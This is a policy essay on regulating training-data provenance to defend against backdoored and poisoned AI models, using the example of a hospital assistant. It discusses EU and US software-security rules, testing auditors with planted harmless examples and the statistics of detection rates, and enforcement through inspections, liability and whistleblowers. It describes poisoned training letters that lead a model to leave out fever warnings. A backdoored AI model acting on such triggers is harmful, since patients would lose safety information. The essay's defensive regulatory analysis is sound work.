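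In October the Commission published draft procedural rules for the AI systems it supervises directly. These are systems built by the company that made the underlying model, or built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A longer period is useful because a backdoor may stay dormant for years. The hospital group's assistant would fall outside these rules because its vendor built it on another company's model.

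### The precedent from ordinary software

The United States has already tried to make software suppliers vouch for their security. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to SolarWinds' software before the company signed it, so customers installed it as a genuine update. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021.

The US standards institute then wrote a framework for developing software securely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts that in 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain statements from their suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed this guidance. The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

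Suppliers assessed themselves under this requirement, which the Trump administration withdrew on 23 January 2026. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026)). In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) told agencies that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome" accounting, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and neglected insecure hardware.

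Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the form and may require suppliers by contract to provide a software bill of materials on request. A company that sells hospital software to three agencies could now get a different set of questions from each, or no questions from any of them.

Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reports that experts were dismayed by the decision. Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation form was a heavy burden. He argues that any company with a mature security programme would produce the necessary evidence anyway. His group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the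 practices in the framework. Lipner is probably right about large companies, but a small vendor without such a programme would have had to build one.

Six months after the withdrawal, CISA and its partners published a stricter description of what a software bill of materials should contain. It covers every component, however deeply nested, whereas the 2021 version covered only the top level. Suppliers should also include hashes and the author's signature, issue a new list with each version and correct errors promptly. The description is not legally binding, and the duty to vouch for security had ended earlier that year.

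The lists may also be inaccurate. The 2021 version told buyers to tolerate mistakes. CISA now writes that tools have improved enough for buyers to expect accurate data, but it gives no error rate and treats methods for checking accuracy as out of scope. For AI, the licence errors the Data Provenance Initiative found are discouraging, and Erfan and colleagues measured only how complete the records were.

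For ordinary software, CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program and detect components missing from the vendor's list. These tools can work because copied code usually leaves recognisable traces. No tool can list the documents a model learned from by analysing its weights, so an inspector who doubts a vendor's provenance record has to check it against other records, such as invoices, emails and access logs.

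### Testing an auditor with planted examples

A regulator that cannot check every dataset can test the auditors who do, using the same kind of trial that the hospital group could run on the vendor's screening. For example, the regulator could add 20 harmless, secretly marked examples to a copy of the vendor's dataset and give the copy to the vendor's auditor. If the auditor finds 12 of them, the detection rate is 60%.

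With only 20 examples, luck plays a large part. The 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. To find the lower limit, a statistician looks for the true detection rate *p* at which an auditor would find 12 or more only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 12 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from 20. The upper limit is the rate at which the auditor would find 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the regulator planted 100 examples and the auditor found 60, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

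The result applies only to the kinds of examples that the regulator planted, and a single average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose half the planted letters contained an odd repeated phrase and half lacked a warning:

| Kind of example | Planted | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd repeated phrase | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Missing warning | 10 | 2 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
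| Both kinds | 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |

This auditor would be a poor choice for the hospital group, which is mainly worried about missing warnings. The regulator should publish the result for each kind, along with the number of false alarms.

The 60% figure also doesn't predict whether the auditor would catch a real attack. One dishonest writer's letters would probably resemble each other, so an auditor who missed the first might well miss the rest. If the auditor instead had an independent 60% chance of spotting each of 50 poisoned letters, the chance of missing all 50 would be practically zero.

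To keep the test fair, the regulator has to supply a new hash for the copy, because adding examples changes the dataset's hash and the auditor would notice the mismatch. Auditors who know they are being tested may also work harder than usual. The planted examples should be harmless in case someone trains on the copy by mistake, but making an example more harmless also makes it less like a real attack. For instance, a letter that tells a patient to bring an umbrella is safe to plant, but an auditor who finds it might still miss a letter that leaves out a fever warning.

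### Ways to make enforcement work

Matching the duties to the risk would save the most work. For example, a model that suggests menus in the hospital canteen does not need an audit of 4,800 examples. Vendors have a reason to understate the risk, but an authority can judge a product by its actual use and by the harm an unnoticed error could do. It can also ask every vendor for quick checks such as hashes, whatever the risk.

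Authorities could let vendors keep their records and produce them only when an inspector asks, which would spare them routine filings. Vendors might then write careless or false records, since hardly anyone would read them. Random inspections would help if they are thorough. If the authority inspects 5% of vendors a year and the maximum fine is €600,000, a vendor that lied about its audit would face an expected fine of up to €30,000 a year, more than the €13,800 cost of an honest audit. But if inspectors caught only half of the lies and imposed half the maximum fine, the expected fine would be €7,500, which is less than the cost of the audit.

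Independent auditors could work inside the vendor's offices under a duty of secrecy, which would protect trade secrets better than sending files to an authority. The Commission's October draft has a similar arrangement in reverse, where companies under investigation would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The authority could assign auditors from a list and charge the vendor, to address the usual objection that a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor will choose a lenient one. It could also drop auditors who do badly on tests with planted examples.

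Liability would give vendors a reason to look for backdoors even without inspections. However, an injured patient would struggle to prove how a poisoned training example led a model to omit a warning. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive eases this problem. It treats software as a product, does not require the patient to prove negligence, and lets a court presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. Keeping good records therefore helps a vendor defend itself. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so a vendor may have to pay for a fault inherited from a free base model. A small vendor might go bankrupt before paying, which is an argument for requiring insurance.

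Some backdoors will be found only because somebody reports them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, as Mondaq points out. Reports can greatly narrow the search, even though some may be mistaken or malicious and could waste weeks of a small authority's time. If someone at the labelling contractor names one writer, the inspector can go straight to that person's examples. The protection is weakest for labelling workers, who may need it most, because many of them live outside the EU and may never have heard of the AI Office.

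### Should provenance records be compulsory?

Some policymakers want the law to require provenance records, others want it to judge results, and others would focus mainly on limiting what models may do. Few hold only one of these views.

European lawmakers come closest to the first view, since the AI Act requires some records of where data came from. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defends the template for public training summaries as a way to build trust in AI, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The best argument for compulsory records is that nobody can recreate them later. If the contractor did not note who wrote each letter in 2025, an inspector cannot find out in 2029.

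Vought is the most prominent critic of compulsory paperwork. He was writing about ordinary software, but his complaint that suppliers can comply without becoming more secure applies equally to a bill of materials for AI. He does not propose a general test of results, because he wants each agency to decide what evidence it needs. The people drafting the European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 lean towards results in another way, by seeking objective criteria for whether a measure achieves its goal.

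Judging by results works well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but backdoors do not show up that way, so a regulator that waited for bad results might act only after patients had been hurt. The regulator could instead measure how many planted examples an auditor finds, or how many deliberately backdoored models a scanner detects. These measurements are available before anything goes wrong, but they cover only attacks that the tester thought of.

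Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting a model's permissions and requiring human approval, as well as checking data. The Commission's Joint Research Centre accepts that a provider may have to reduce risk by other means when it cannot secure the model itself. These limits work against a backdoor from any source, including a base model with a secret training set. They work less well when the model is useful because nobody checks its output. A bank, for instance, cannot have staff approve millions of card payments a day.

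For high-stakes uses, the case for requiring a short record is stronger than the case against it. The vendor would record each component's source, version and hash, and a name or code for the writer of each training example. These details are easy to record during the work but hard to reconstruct later. The case for requiring a long form is much weaker, because inspectors can't reliably verify most of the entries and small vendors would spend money on it that could have paid for an audit.
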